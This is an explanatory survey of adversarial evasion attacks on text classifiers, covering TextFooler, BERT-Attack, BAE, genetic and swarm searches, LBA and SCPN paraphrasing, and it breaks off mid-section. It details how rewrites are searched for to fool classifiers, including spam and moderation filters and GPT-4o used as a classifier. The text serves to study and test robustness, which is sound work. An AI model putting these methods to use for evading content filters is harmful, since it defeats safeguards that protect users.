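# Generative and search-based adversarial attacks on text classifiers

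## Adversarial rewrites and the two ways of finding them

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are systems that sort film reviews into positive and negative or mark claims as true or false. An adversarial attack rewrites an input so that the classifier gets it wrong, while a human reader would still give the text the same label. Spammers can use these attacks to get past filters, and researchers use them to test how a classifier handles wording its makers did not anticipate. The practice is older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that in 2004 two groups demonstrated adversarial examples against linear classifiers used in spam filters.

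Much of the later research began with images, where an attacker can change pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice. But two different strings of words can always be told apart, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Anyone defining an adversarial text therefore has to specify what must stay the same.

In their one-word example, a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT correctly labels the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the classifier label it positive, though a reader would still not take it for praise.

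### The definition

Write x for the original sentence and y for its true label, the one a careful human reader would give it. Write f for the classifier under attack, the victim model, so that f(x) is the predicted label. The attack starts from an input that the victim gets right, f(x) = y, and looks for a rewrite x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y, while h(x′) = y,

where h(x′) is the label a careful reader would give the rewrite. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) defines a valid adversarial example by this pair of conditions, and adds that x′ has to be similar enough to x, reasonably fluent and grammatical.

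Some papers, including *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), write the first condition as f(x′) ≠ f(x). The two versions agree when the victim classifies x correctly. If it misclassifies x, a rewrite that corrects the prediction also satisfies f(x′) ≠ f(x), though it is not really an attack. Starting only from correctly classified inputs avoids this problem.

Morris and colleagues generalize the definition. A goal function returns true if the attack has achieved its goal against the victim model, and constraints C₁ … Cₙ each return true if x′ is still acceptable as a version of x. A successful example passes all of them. The goal may be untargeted (any wrong label) or targeted (one particular wrong label), though these are the same when there are only two labels. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's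 day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A string of typos breaks the limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but may make a reader suspect tampering, which some attackers need to avoid.

"Same meaning" and "same true label" are different conditions, though they nearly coincide for film reviews. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the true label. Conversely, turning a complaint about a film's acting into one about its plot changes the meaning, but the true label is still negative.

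Violating the condition on the true label is the most damaging failure for an attack, because the resulting example can look like a success. TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, turned a review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one about "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The predicted label changed from positive to negative, but a reader's label presumably would too, so the victim classifier made no mistake and the example is invalid.

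Papers often call this "flipping the label", which can mean changing either the classifier's prediction or the text's true label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) uses "label-flipping" for examples that change the victim classifier's prediction, and reports that only 58% of the label-flipping examples written by people kept their true sentiment. In the rest, the true sentiment changed too. Security researchers also use "label flipping" for an unrelated attack on training data. As *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes it, the attacker alters labels in the training set but leaves the texts alone, for instance by marking some spam as legitimate mail so that the filter learns to let spam through. NIST classifies this attack as poisoning, which happens during training, and adversarial rewrites as evasion, which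 happens after the model is in use. This section covers only evasion.

### What the attacker can observe

Finding x′ is much easier for an attacker who can look inside the victim. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four levels of access.

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model and can compute gradients. The gradient measures how steeply the victim model's error (its "loss") changes with a small change in each of the numbers that represent the text. For a word swap that turns the representation x into g(x), the dot product of the gradient with the difference, ∂l/∂x · (g(x) − x), estimates how much the swap will raise the loss. The attacker can therefore rank every candidate swap with one backward pass through the model. The estimate assumes that the loss is close to a straight line around x, which is doubtful for a jump from one word to another. *Token-Modification Adversarial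 Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that the assumption probably fails in most cases, but notes that the search usually finds an adversarial example anyway.

Score-based access, also called soft-label access, shows the attacker the victim's confidence in each label but not its internals. The attacker can therefore measure progress with each query (a text submitted to the victim), even before the predicted label changes. If a swap lowers the confidence in "negative" from 0.98 to 0.71, the predicted label is the same, but the attacker knows to keep the swap.

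In the hard-label setting, also called decision-based, only the predicted label comes back, and a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. Attackers can recover some of the missing information by spending queries on it. PivotAttack does so by picking a small set of words S, scrambling or hiding the other words at random, and counting how often the predicted label survives:

p(S) = the expected share of such altered texts z for which f(z) = f(x).

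A high value means that keeping the words in S tends to keep the prediction the same. In the fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" has the highest value of any single word, but adding "character" is needed to pass the threshold. The attack then replaces both words with near-synonyms. It has used a fraction computed from many labels in place of a single confidence score, and each label takes a query. This is why query budgets matter so much in hard-label papers. Liang and colleagues, for example, compare attacks at 100 queries per input.

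A blind attacker sees no outputs from the victim model. One remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and hopes the same rewrites also fool the victim.

How much access an attacker realistically has depends on the system. NIST regards black-box attacks, which need no knowledge of the target model's internals, as the most practical, and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test the worst case. Many publicly shared models return confidence scores, so score-based attacks are also plausible. A moderation system that only accepts or rejects posts limits its users to the hard-label setting.

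### Search attacks and generative attacks

Most published attacks on text are search attacks. They treat the sentence as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and change these one after another, querying the victim classifier along the way, until the predicted label changes or the options run out. In their 2021 survey, Roth and colleagues call these token-modification attacks and divide each into a goal, a set of allowed changes, a set of constraints and a search method.

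The allowed changes can come from a thesaurus, from a word embedding, which represents words as points in space and places words used in similar contexts close together, or from a language model that predicts what could fill a blank. A greedy search makes the best change at each step, a beam search keeps several partly changed sentences, and a genetic algorithm combines parts of promising candidates. Many attacks with different names differ in only one of these components.

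A generative attack uses a text-generating model to rewrite the whole sentence. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) treat the task like translation, with the original text as input and an adversarial version as output. They argue that search attacks can be slow, because a good search can need very many queries per input, especially for long texts. They also find search attacks too narrow, since a series of word swaps will hardly ever produce a real paraphrase or a change of style. They acknowledge that generative models are hard to train for this task. The output has to fool the victim classifier and meet the constraints, and it may be ungrammatical, repetitive or irrelevant.

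The two complaints have separate causes. A search attack is slow because it starts from nothing with every input, and it is narrow because it works on one token at a time. The contrast between "search" and "generative" attacks therefore combines two independent choices. An attack can rewrite either tokens or sentences, and it can either run a new search for each input or rely on training done beforehand, and all four combinations exist.

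TextFooler replaces words and searches afresh for every sentence. XARELLO also replaces words, but uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to learn in advance which replacements tend to work on a given victim classifier. Roth and colleagues (2024) rewrite whole sentences and also train in advance, fine-tuning a paraphrasing model with a reward that grows as the victim's confidence in the true label drops. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, rewrite whole sentences too, but search afresh for each claim. One language-model agent rewrites the claim, and another revises the first agent's instructions after each failure. The attack involves no fine-tuning, uses only the victim's predicted labels as feedback, and makes at most ten queries per claim.

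| Unit rewritten | Fresh search for each input | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Token | TextFooler | XARELLO |
| Sentence | Two-agent rewriting (Bethany and colleagues) | Paraphraser trained against the victim (Roth and colleagues) |

The line between the rows is fairly sharp, but the line between the columns is a matter of degree. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) first trains a generator on unlabelled text to turn vectors into sentences. For each input x, the attack then tries vectors near the one that corresponds to x and queries the victim with the resulting sentences. The method belongs on the left because its training, though extensive, doesn't involve the victim, and the search for an error begins only when the input arrives. SCPN, a network that paraphrases a sentence into a chosen syntactic form, also learns from text without reference to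 any victim. The trained paraphraser in the bottom right corner still searches, producing 48 candidates per sentence and querying the victim with them to see which ones work.

The table is most useful for comparing the two families. A word-swapping search edits individual words and does its computation during the attack, whereas a trained paraphraser rewrites whole sentences and does much of its computation beforehand, in training. If the paraphraser performs better, that result alone doesn't show whether the advantage comes from whole-sentence rewriting or from prior training.

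### The automatic checks

An attack may try hundreds of candidate rewrites for one sentence, too many for human readers to judge. It therefore applies the definition's constraints through automatic checks, each of which measures something slightly different from what the definition requires.

*Embedding similarity* is a proxy for similarity of meaning. A sentence encoder turns the two texts into vectors u and v, and the check computes the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. In the 2024 paper, Roth and colleagues reject any rewrite that scores below 0.8. Search attacks often apply the same measure to single words, but ordinary word embeddings put "fast" close to "slow" because they appear in the same contexts. "Counter-fitted" embeddings correct for this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms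 apart.

An attack can use an *entailment model* to check approximately whether a rewrite has the same true label as the original. Given a premise and a hypothesis, such a model estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In an example that Zhao and colleagues take from a standard dataset, "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" contradicts "The man is walking his dog". The attack can submit the original as the premise and the rewrite as the hypothesis. Roth and colleagues discard a rewrite if the estimated probability of contradiction reaches 0.2.

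I would expect two weak spots.

A rewrite that only drops the verdict does not contradict the original. One reviewer quoted in the same paper grants that a film is ambitious and well-intentioned but complains that it "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". Cutting the text off just before the complaint would remove the criticism without denying it, although a separate rule that the lengths may differ by at most 30 characters would catch this case. The other weakness is that an entailment model is itself a text classifier, so it is open to the same attacks. Zhao and colleagues changed one model's output from "contradiction" to "entailment" by changing the hypothesis about the dog to "The man is walking by the dog". An attack that tries enough candidates may find rewrites that fool both the victim and the check.

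*Grammaticality classifiers* are trained on sentences that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, and return the probability that a new sentence is acceptable. The 2024 paper uses a threshold of 0.5. Older rule-based checkers, such as LanguageTool, apply thousands of hand-written rules and count the errors. Either tool should flag the change from "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", but neither checks whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning.

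*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and for a text of n words

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Researchers take low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but it is a rough one, since a dull sentence scores well and a correct sentence with rare words scores badly. Some attacks use perplexity to filter candidates, while Roth and colleagues only report it afterwards.

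The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified rewrite that passes its automatic checks. Loosening the thresholds for these checks can therefore raise the rate without improving the attack. Validity is the share of those successful rewrites whose true label human raters find unchanged. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) measures validity by asking people to label the rewrites and comparing their answers with the labels in the original dataset.

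## TextFooler: searching for word replacements

TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until the predicted label changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* as a simple baseline, and researchers still compare new search attacks with it. The strongest model they attacked was BERT, a leading text classifier at the time. BERT is now dated, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. The method is less dated, and two attacks from the summer of 2026 still work by replacing single words and checking the target model's outputs.

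One of the paper's examples is a sentence from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which changed the victim model's prediction from negative to positive.

### How the attack works

TextFooler needs score-based access. It first finds out which words the prediction depends on. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened sentence, and records how far the confidence in the true label falls. Write F_y(x) for the victim's confidence that x has label y, and x∖wᵢ for the sentence without its i-th word. If the predicted label survives the deletion, the importance of the word is

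I(wᵢ) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖wᵢ).

If the deletion changes the predicted label to another label z, the rise in confidence for z counts too:

I(wᵢ) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖wᵢ)] + [F_z(x∖wᵢ) − F_z(x)].

Suppose the victim is 95% confident that the review above is negative. If removing "contrived" lowers that confidence to 60%, the word scores 0.35. If removing "estranged" lowers it to 40%, the predicted label changes to positive. Confidence in the positive label has then risen from 5% to 60%, so the word scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. The extra term moves words that can change the prediction on their own to the top of the ranking.

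The attack then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, mainly to protect the grammar. The stop list also contains "not", "no" and "never", so TextFooler can't reverse a sentence by swapping out one of these negations. It goes through the remaining words from the most important down, and does the following for each:

1. It lists the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
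2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discards it if a sentence encoder scores the result below a threshold ε.
4. It queries the victim with the sentences that are left. If any of them changes the predicted label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the confidence in the true label most, and goes on to the next word.

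If no words remain and the prediction still holds, the attack has failed.

Jin and colleagues give no value for ε, and their released code also differs from the paper. According to comments in the source code of TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements many published attacks, the released code sets the minimum word similarity to 0.5 rather than 0.7. For sentences, the released code subtracts the angle between the two vectors from 1 and requires a result of at least 0.5, but its programmers forgot to divide the angle by π. This makes the check much stricter than "0.5" suggests, because the angle can be at most half a radian (about 29 degrees), which corresponds to a cosine of 0.88.

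Other settings make TextAttack's version looser. It compares only a window of 15 words, skips the sentence check for shorter texts, and lets nouns replace verbs. Both TextAttack and the paper's pseudocode compare each candidate with the sentence as it stands after earlier swaps, so the meaning can drift a little with every replacement. In attacks on BERT, the finished rewrites of short film reviews had an average similarity of only 0.65 to the originals.

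Some bad replacements pass TextFooler's checks. In one example from Jin and colleagues, "One man shows the ransom money to the other", the attack replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to a different sense of the word. In another sentence, it replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". Other errors depend on the task. Changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" would do no harm in a film review, but it can change the true label when the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another.

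On short film reviews, which average 20 words, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. That is an attack success rate of about 87%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review. Longer reviews from the film site IMDB, at 215 words on average, needed changes to only 6.1% of their words but took 1,134 queries. An older kind of classifier, a convolutional network that looks at short runs of words, got every one of the rewritten IMDB reviews wrong. (How human readers judge the rewrites is a separate matter from these figures.)

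### What the search can and cannot reach

Suppose a text has W replaceable words with T candidates each. Every word can stay as it is or take one of T replacements, so the number of possible variants, leaving out the original, is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

If each of ten words in a text can be kept or replaced with one of eight candidates, there are 9¹⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion, variants of the original. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 40 days.

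TextFooler's ranking avoids nearly all of this work. For a 20-word sentence in which those ten words are replaceable, the attack uses 20 queries on deletions and at most 10 × 8 = 80 on candidates, or about 100. Its measured average of 166 queries on short reviews is higher because a word can have up to 50 candidates.

The 3.5 billion variants also cover a narrow range of rewordings. Each keeps the original's word count, word order and stop words. The search can't reorder the clauses ("Totally estranged from reality, the characters are cast in impossibly contrived situations"), change the voice ("The script casts the characters in impossibly contrived situations"), or replace "estranged from reality" with the single word "unbelievable". A classifier could classify every variant correctly and still misclassify an ordinary paraphrase, so a failed search is weak evidence that the classifier is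 robust.

### Candidates from a language model

TextFooler's embedding gives a word the same neighbours wherever it appears, so the candidates for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" may include "broke". Two attacks from April 2020 avoid this by taking candidates from BERT, a masked language model. Such models are trained to fill in hidden words, so their suggestions depend on the rest of the sentence.

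BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words almost as TextFooler does, but replaces each word with a blank instead of deleting it. To find replacements, it gives BERT the sentence with no words hidden and takes the K most probable words at each position. Keeping each word visible draws the predictions towards words of similar meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as plausible a prediction. A single pass through the model also yields candidates for the whole sentence.

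BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the attack has to consider combinations of replacement pieces. With K candidates for each of t pieces, there are Kᵗ combinations, and the attack keeps those with the lowest perplexity. In sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.

On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1%, using 273 queries per review and changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 6.6%, but used 743 queries per review and changed 12.8% of the words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of BERT-Attack's candidate replacements are still antonyms or unrelated words. One of their successful attacks changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", which a reader may no longer take as plain praise.

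*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word to be replaced, so BERT sees only the context and may well suggest "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". The attack relies on filters to catch such cases. It takes BERT's 50 best suggestions and keeps those that have the same part of speech as the original word and give a sentence whose encoder similarity to the original is at least 0.8. BAE can also insert words by placing a blank beside an existing word for BERT to fill. This can make the text longer, but the original words stay in order.

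TextFooler's output differs in style from BAE's. It turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises" from the same sentence.

But BAE's more natural replacements were less effective against BERT than TextFooler's. On short film reviews, BAE with replacement alone reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, whereas TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that the BERT that proposes words and the BERT under attack are too closely related, so words the first predicts have little effect on the second. When BAE could both replace a word and insert another next to it, accuracy fell to 19.2%, lower than with TextFooler.

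TextFooler's result here, 30.7%, is well above the 11.5% that Jin and colleagues measured on the same collection of reviews. Each team trained its own BERT and set up its own comparison, so figures from separate papers are a poor guide to which attack is better. Comparisons between search algorithms have the same problem.

### Alternatives to greedy search

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE are all greedy. They fix one position at a time and never revisit it, so they can fail even when a solution exists. Suppose a word has two candidate replacements, a and b. Candidate a lowers the victim's confidence to 0.70 and b only to 0.80, so a greedy search picks a. If b and a later swap would together have fooled the victim by lowering its confidence to 0.40, but no later swap works with a, the attack fails.

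Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly changed sentences. At each step it tries every candidate at every unchanged word in each of them, and carries the best b results forward. A beam width of 1 gives a plain greedy search without the ranking, and with a width of 2 or more the weaker first swap in the example could survive. (The later attack BeamAttack takes its name from this method.)

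Genetic search keeps a population of candidate sentences. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which predates TextFooler, describes an attack that starts with 60 copies of the sentence, each with one random word changed. To change a word, the attack finds its eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that a language model ranks as most plausible in context, and picks the one that most raises the victim's confidence in the wrong label. It then selects pairs of parents, favouring those closer to success, and creates a child from each pair by taking each word at random from either parent. Each child receives one more change, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 generations. Against a recurrent network on IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, while greedily repeating the same word-changing step succeeded 52% of the time.

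*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) uses a genetic algorithm to make a text that already fools the victim model as similar as possible to the original. The attack starts from such a text because, without confidence scores, it cannot measure progress towards a wrong prediction.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) searches for word replacements with particle swarm optimization, a method modeled on flocks of birds. Each of its 60 "particles" is one version of the sentence. A particle moves by copying words from the best version it has found so far and from the best that any particle has found. Its "velocity" at each position sets the probability of copying the word there. During the search, the chance of moving towards the particle's own best version falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the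 chance of moving towards the shared best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the swarm spreads out first and gathers later. The attack also swaps words at random, less often as a sentence moves away from the original, and stops these swaps once half the words differ.

These methods differ greatly in how many queries they need. The table shows the maximum for each method on the earlier sentence, which has ten replaceable words and eight candidates for each word. The genetic and swarm figures come from the growth rates in the second column, assuming 60 members and 20 rounds. An attack usually succeeds or stops long before reaching these limits.

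| Search method | Queries grow with | Upper limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | W × T | 100 |
| Greedy without ranking | W² × T | 440 |
| Beam search, width 8 | width × W² × T | 2,960 |
| Genetic search | rounds × population × T | 9,600 |
| Particle swarm | rounds × population × W × T | 96,000 |

### A fair comparison of search algorithms

A new attack usually changes the candidates and the checks as well as the search algorithm, so it may succeed more often simply because it allows more rewrites. For example, Jin and colleagues reported a success rate on IMDB of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack, but the two attacks filter their candidates differently.

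Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separated these factors by running each search algorithm with the same candidates and checks. They did this in three search spaces. The first used neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. The second used HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words down into basic units of meaning, and allowed swaps between words with the same units. The third used synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. All three required the same part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9, though the measure of similarity varied. The table gives their results for BERT on 500 short film reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

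| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Random word order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Greedy without ranking | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic search | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
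| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

The choice of search space affected the success rate more than the choice of algorithm. Plain greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of reviews with embedding neighbours and on 78.6% with HowNet, while all the methods using embedding neighbours were within five points of each other. The algorithm mattered more in the larger HowNet space, where ranking by deletion fell far behind beam search. The method in the first row used almost the same search as TextFooler and a similar source of candidates, but with stricter checks and a different BERT. Its success rate was 17%, compared with about 87% for TextFooler's own.

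The elaborate algorithms gained little from their extra queries. Across the experiments, excluding one extreme case, particle swarm search used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for an average gain of 1.2% in success rate. Genetic search needed more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in one of the 15. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word ranking for longer ones. On Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, ranking by deletion succeeded 54.3% of the time with 238 queries, while beam search succeeded 67.3% of the time with 9,674.

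The result in the "random word order" row is surprising because Jin and colleagues had found the ranking essential. When they shuffled the order, BERT's accuracy under attack on short reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. But they let the shuffled attack change only as many words as the ranked one, whereas the benchmark let it continue through the whole text. With enough swaps, a random order often succeeds too, but it changes more of the text. On Yelp reviews with embedding neighbours, it altered 8.2% of the words, compared with 6.9% for ranking by deletion and 3.2% for beam search. The ranking's main benefit may therefore be fewer changes rather than more successes.

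### Two attacks from 2026

GAversary, a genetic attack from June 2026, shows that attacks are still difficult to compare. As described in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), it starts with a population in which each member has up to five changed words. (The paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another.) To replace a word, the attack hides it, uses up to four words on either side to estimate where the missing word should lie in an embedding, and takes the nearest words as candidates. It keeps the candidate that moves the victim's prediction furthest in the wrong direction. Crossover then mixes the lists of changes from two parents.

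On short film reviews, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5% and A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient, reduced it to 59.8%. GAversary used more queries per review (133, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T) and changed more of the words (20.7%, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T). News articles were harder to attack, and BERT's accuracy on them fell from 95.1% to 73.2%.

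It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the genetic search. GAversary doesn't check part of speech or sentence similarity, so it searches a much larger space than BAE. By the 2020 benchmark's reasoning, the larger space alone could explain a higher success rate. Singh and colleagues didn't run a version of the attack that would separate the two effects. They also report no human ratings, so the attack's validity is unknown. Some of the changes they describe are plainly bad, such as replacing "over the screen" with "over per screen", or Melbourne with another Australian city in a news story.

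LBA, from July 2026, is a hard-label attack designed for small query budgets. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave it between 50 and 1,000 queries per text, depending on the text's length. Like the hard-label genetic attack, LBA first replaces random words with synonyms until the prediction is wrong, then restores original words where it can. The resulting text is misclassified but may read badly, so LBA uses the remaining queries to improve it.

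Earlier hard-label attacks mostly make these improvements greedily. LBA instead adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It picks one of the changed positions at random, proposes another synonym, and scores the resulting text x′ as

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x).

A is higher for positions where earlier changes have often produced a wrong prediction. Q combines four measures of quality, with half the weight on how few words differ from the original, a quarter on similarity of meaning, and the rest on grammar and perplexity. The attack compares the proposal's score with the current text's, also taking into account how similar each is to the original, and accepts or rejects the proposal partly at random. It queries the victim only with accepted proposals. The sampler can return to a position it has already changed,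 so it can replace an early poor choice.

On short film reviews with a budget of 50 queries, LBA and every other hard-label attack in the comparison had the same 90.7% success rate against BERT, because they all used the same random starting method. LBA produced better text, changing 14.0% of the words while the best rival changed 21.6%. At 150 queries, those figures were 12.1% and 14.4%, and similarity of meaning was practically equal. On IMDB reviews with 400 queries, LBA changed 4.2% of the words and the best rival changed 14.1%.

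Guo and colleagues gave TextFooler access to confidence scores, but it succeeded on only 13.7% of the short reviews with 50 queries and on 73.2% with 150. It did worse than the random start, which had less information, partly because it uses about 20 of its first 50 queries to rank words and rejects swaps that fail the sentence check. The random start has only a part-of-speech filter, so its high success rate also reflects a looser standard.

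LBA also works on chatbots used as classifiers. With 50 queries, it fooled GPT-4o on 71.7% of the short reviews and changed 19.8% of the words. The experiments include no model newer than GPT-4o, which was already old by then.

LBA still makes the kind of word-sense errors seen in 2019. In an example that the paper presents as a good one, it replaced the "notch" in a restaurant review's "top notch" with "buttocks". Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 of LBA's rewrites of IMDB reviews and 50 of its rewrites of short reviews. The answers matched the original label 90.6% of the time for IMDB reviews and 70.4% for short reviews, both the highest of the five hard-label attacks tested. Some short reviews are hard to label even before an attack, and GPT-4o labeled 91.5% of the unaltered ones correctly. But a 70.4% match with only two possible labels suggests that many of the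 successful attacks on short reviews were invalid.

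## SCPN: paraphrasing a sentence into a chosen syntax

Word-replacement attacks leave the structure of a sentence as it is. A syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) mostly changes the structure and keeps many of the words. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained SCPN to paraphrase a sentence into a given target syntax (*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, 2018). From the review sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", it produced "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier that labeled the original correctly got the paraphrase wrong.

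### Training pairs from back-translation

A network can only learn this from a large number of sentence pairs that share a meaning but differ in structure. SCPN's pairs come from machine translation. Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *ParaNMT-50M*, started with over 51 million Czech sentences and their English translations, many of them film subtitles. They machine-translated the Czech sentences into English, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours, and paired each result with the existing English translation. One pair is "it was good in spite of the taste" and "despite the flavor, it felt good".

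Some of the pairs are poor paraphrases. Wieting and Gimpel gave each one an automatic similarity score, and two experts then rated 100 pairs from each of five score ranges. They judged 86 of the 100 pairs in the top range to be strong paraphrases, but only 2 of the 100 in the bottom range. The ratings suggest that the whole collection contains about 30 million strong paraphrases.

Iyyer and colleagues then ran a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, on both sentences of each pair. For "She drove home." the parser returns

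(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))

which describes a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (NP) containing a pronoun, a verb phrase (VP) containing a past-tense verb and a noun, and a full stop. In training, the network receives the first sentence of a pair and the parse of the second, and learns to write the second sentence. It also sees each pair in reverse. Nobody had to write rules for turning statements into questions or moving clauses, because the translated pairs already contain many such changes.

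### From a template to a sentence

SCPN is an encoder-decoder. The encoder turns the input sentence into vectors, and the decoder writes the paraphrase one word or piece of a word at a time. Both are LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text in sequence. At step t, the decoder computes its new state as

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t]),

where w_{t−1} represents the previous word, a_t is a weighted average of the vectors for the input sentence, and z_t is a weighted average of the vectors for the target parse. The weights change at every step, so the decoder can draw on the part of the parse that matters for the next word. When Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without z_t, 38.6% of its paraphrases had the same top-level structure as the input.

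A full parse can run to hundreds of symbols, so it is awkward for a user to supply. SCPN therefore accepts a template, which is only the top two levels of the parse. The template for "She drove home." is S → NP VP. But when the paraphrase network received templates directly, it often lost the meaning and produced short, formulaic sentences. Iyyer and colleagues solved this with a second network of the same design, which uses the original sentence's parse to expand the template into a full parse.

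The review sentence about the suffering child goes through the system as follows:

1. The parser analyses the original, which has "there" as its noun phrase and the rest as its verb phrase.
2. The attack supplies the template S → PP , NP VP, which calls for a prepositional phrase and a comma before the noun phrase and verb phrase.
3. The second network expands this template into a full parse.
4. The paraphrase network writes "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".
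5. A filter compares the result with the original. It requires an overlap in word sequences of at least 0.5 and an embedding similarity of at least 0.7. Here, eight of the nine words are the same.
6. The victim classifier labels the paraphrase.

The method works poorly when the template doesn't suit the sentence. SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into the reasonable "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief" with one template, but into "look at the time the thief comes" with another. Another example is a review that begins "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". The review has no subject, but the template S → ADVP NP VP requires one, so SCPN wrote "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which adds a "he" and drops both opening adjectives. This paraphrase still fooled the classifier, and Iyyer and colleagues list it among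 their adversarial examples.

SCPN also doesn't always produce the syntax it is given. The second network's parses matched the template 99.9% of the time, but only 51.6% of the finished paraphrases did.

Later work suggests that both the fixed templates and the network itself limited the quality of SCPN's paraphrases. In *AESOP*, Sun, Ma and Peng (2021) asked people whether paraphrases were acceptable. When SCPN used its ten fixed templates, 33.0% of its paraphrases were acceptable on one dataset and 17.4% on another. With the same templates, their own system, which builds on a pretrained language model, reached 58.0% and 49.0%. It reached 65.0% and 70.6% when it chose templates for each sentence by looking up which structures had paraphrased similar sentences in its training data.

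### Results against LSTM classifiers

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two bidirectional LSTM classifiers. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The other classified entailment in pairs of short sentences, and the attack on it rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. SCPN used ten templates, drawn at random from the 20 most common in its training data.

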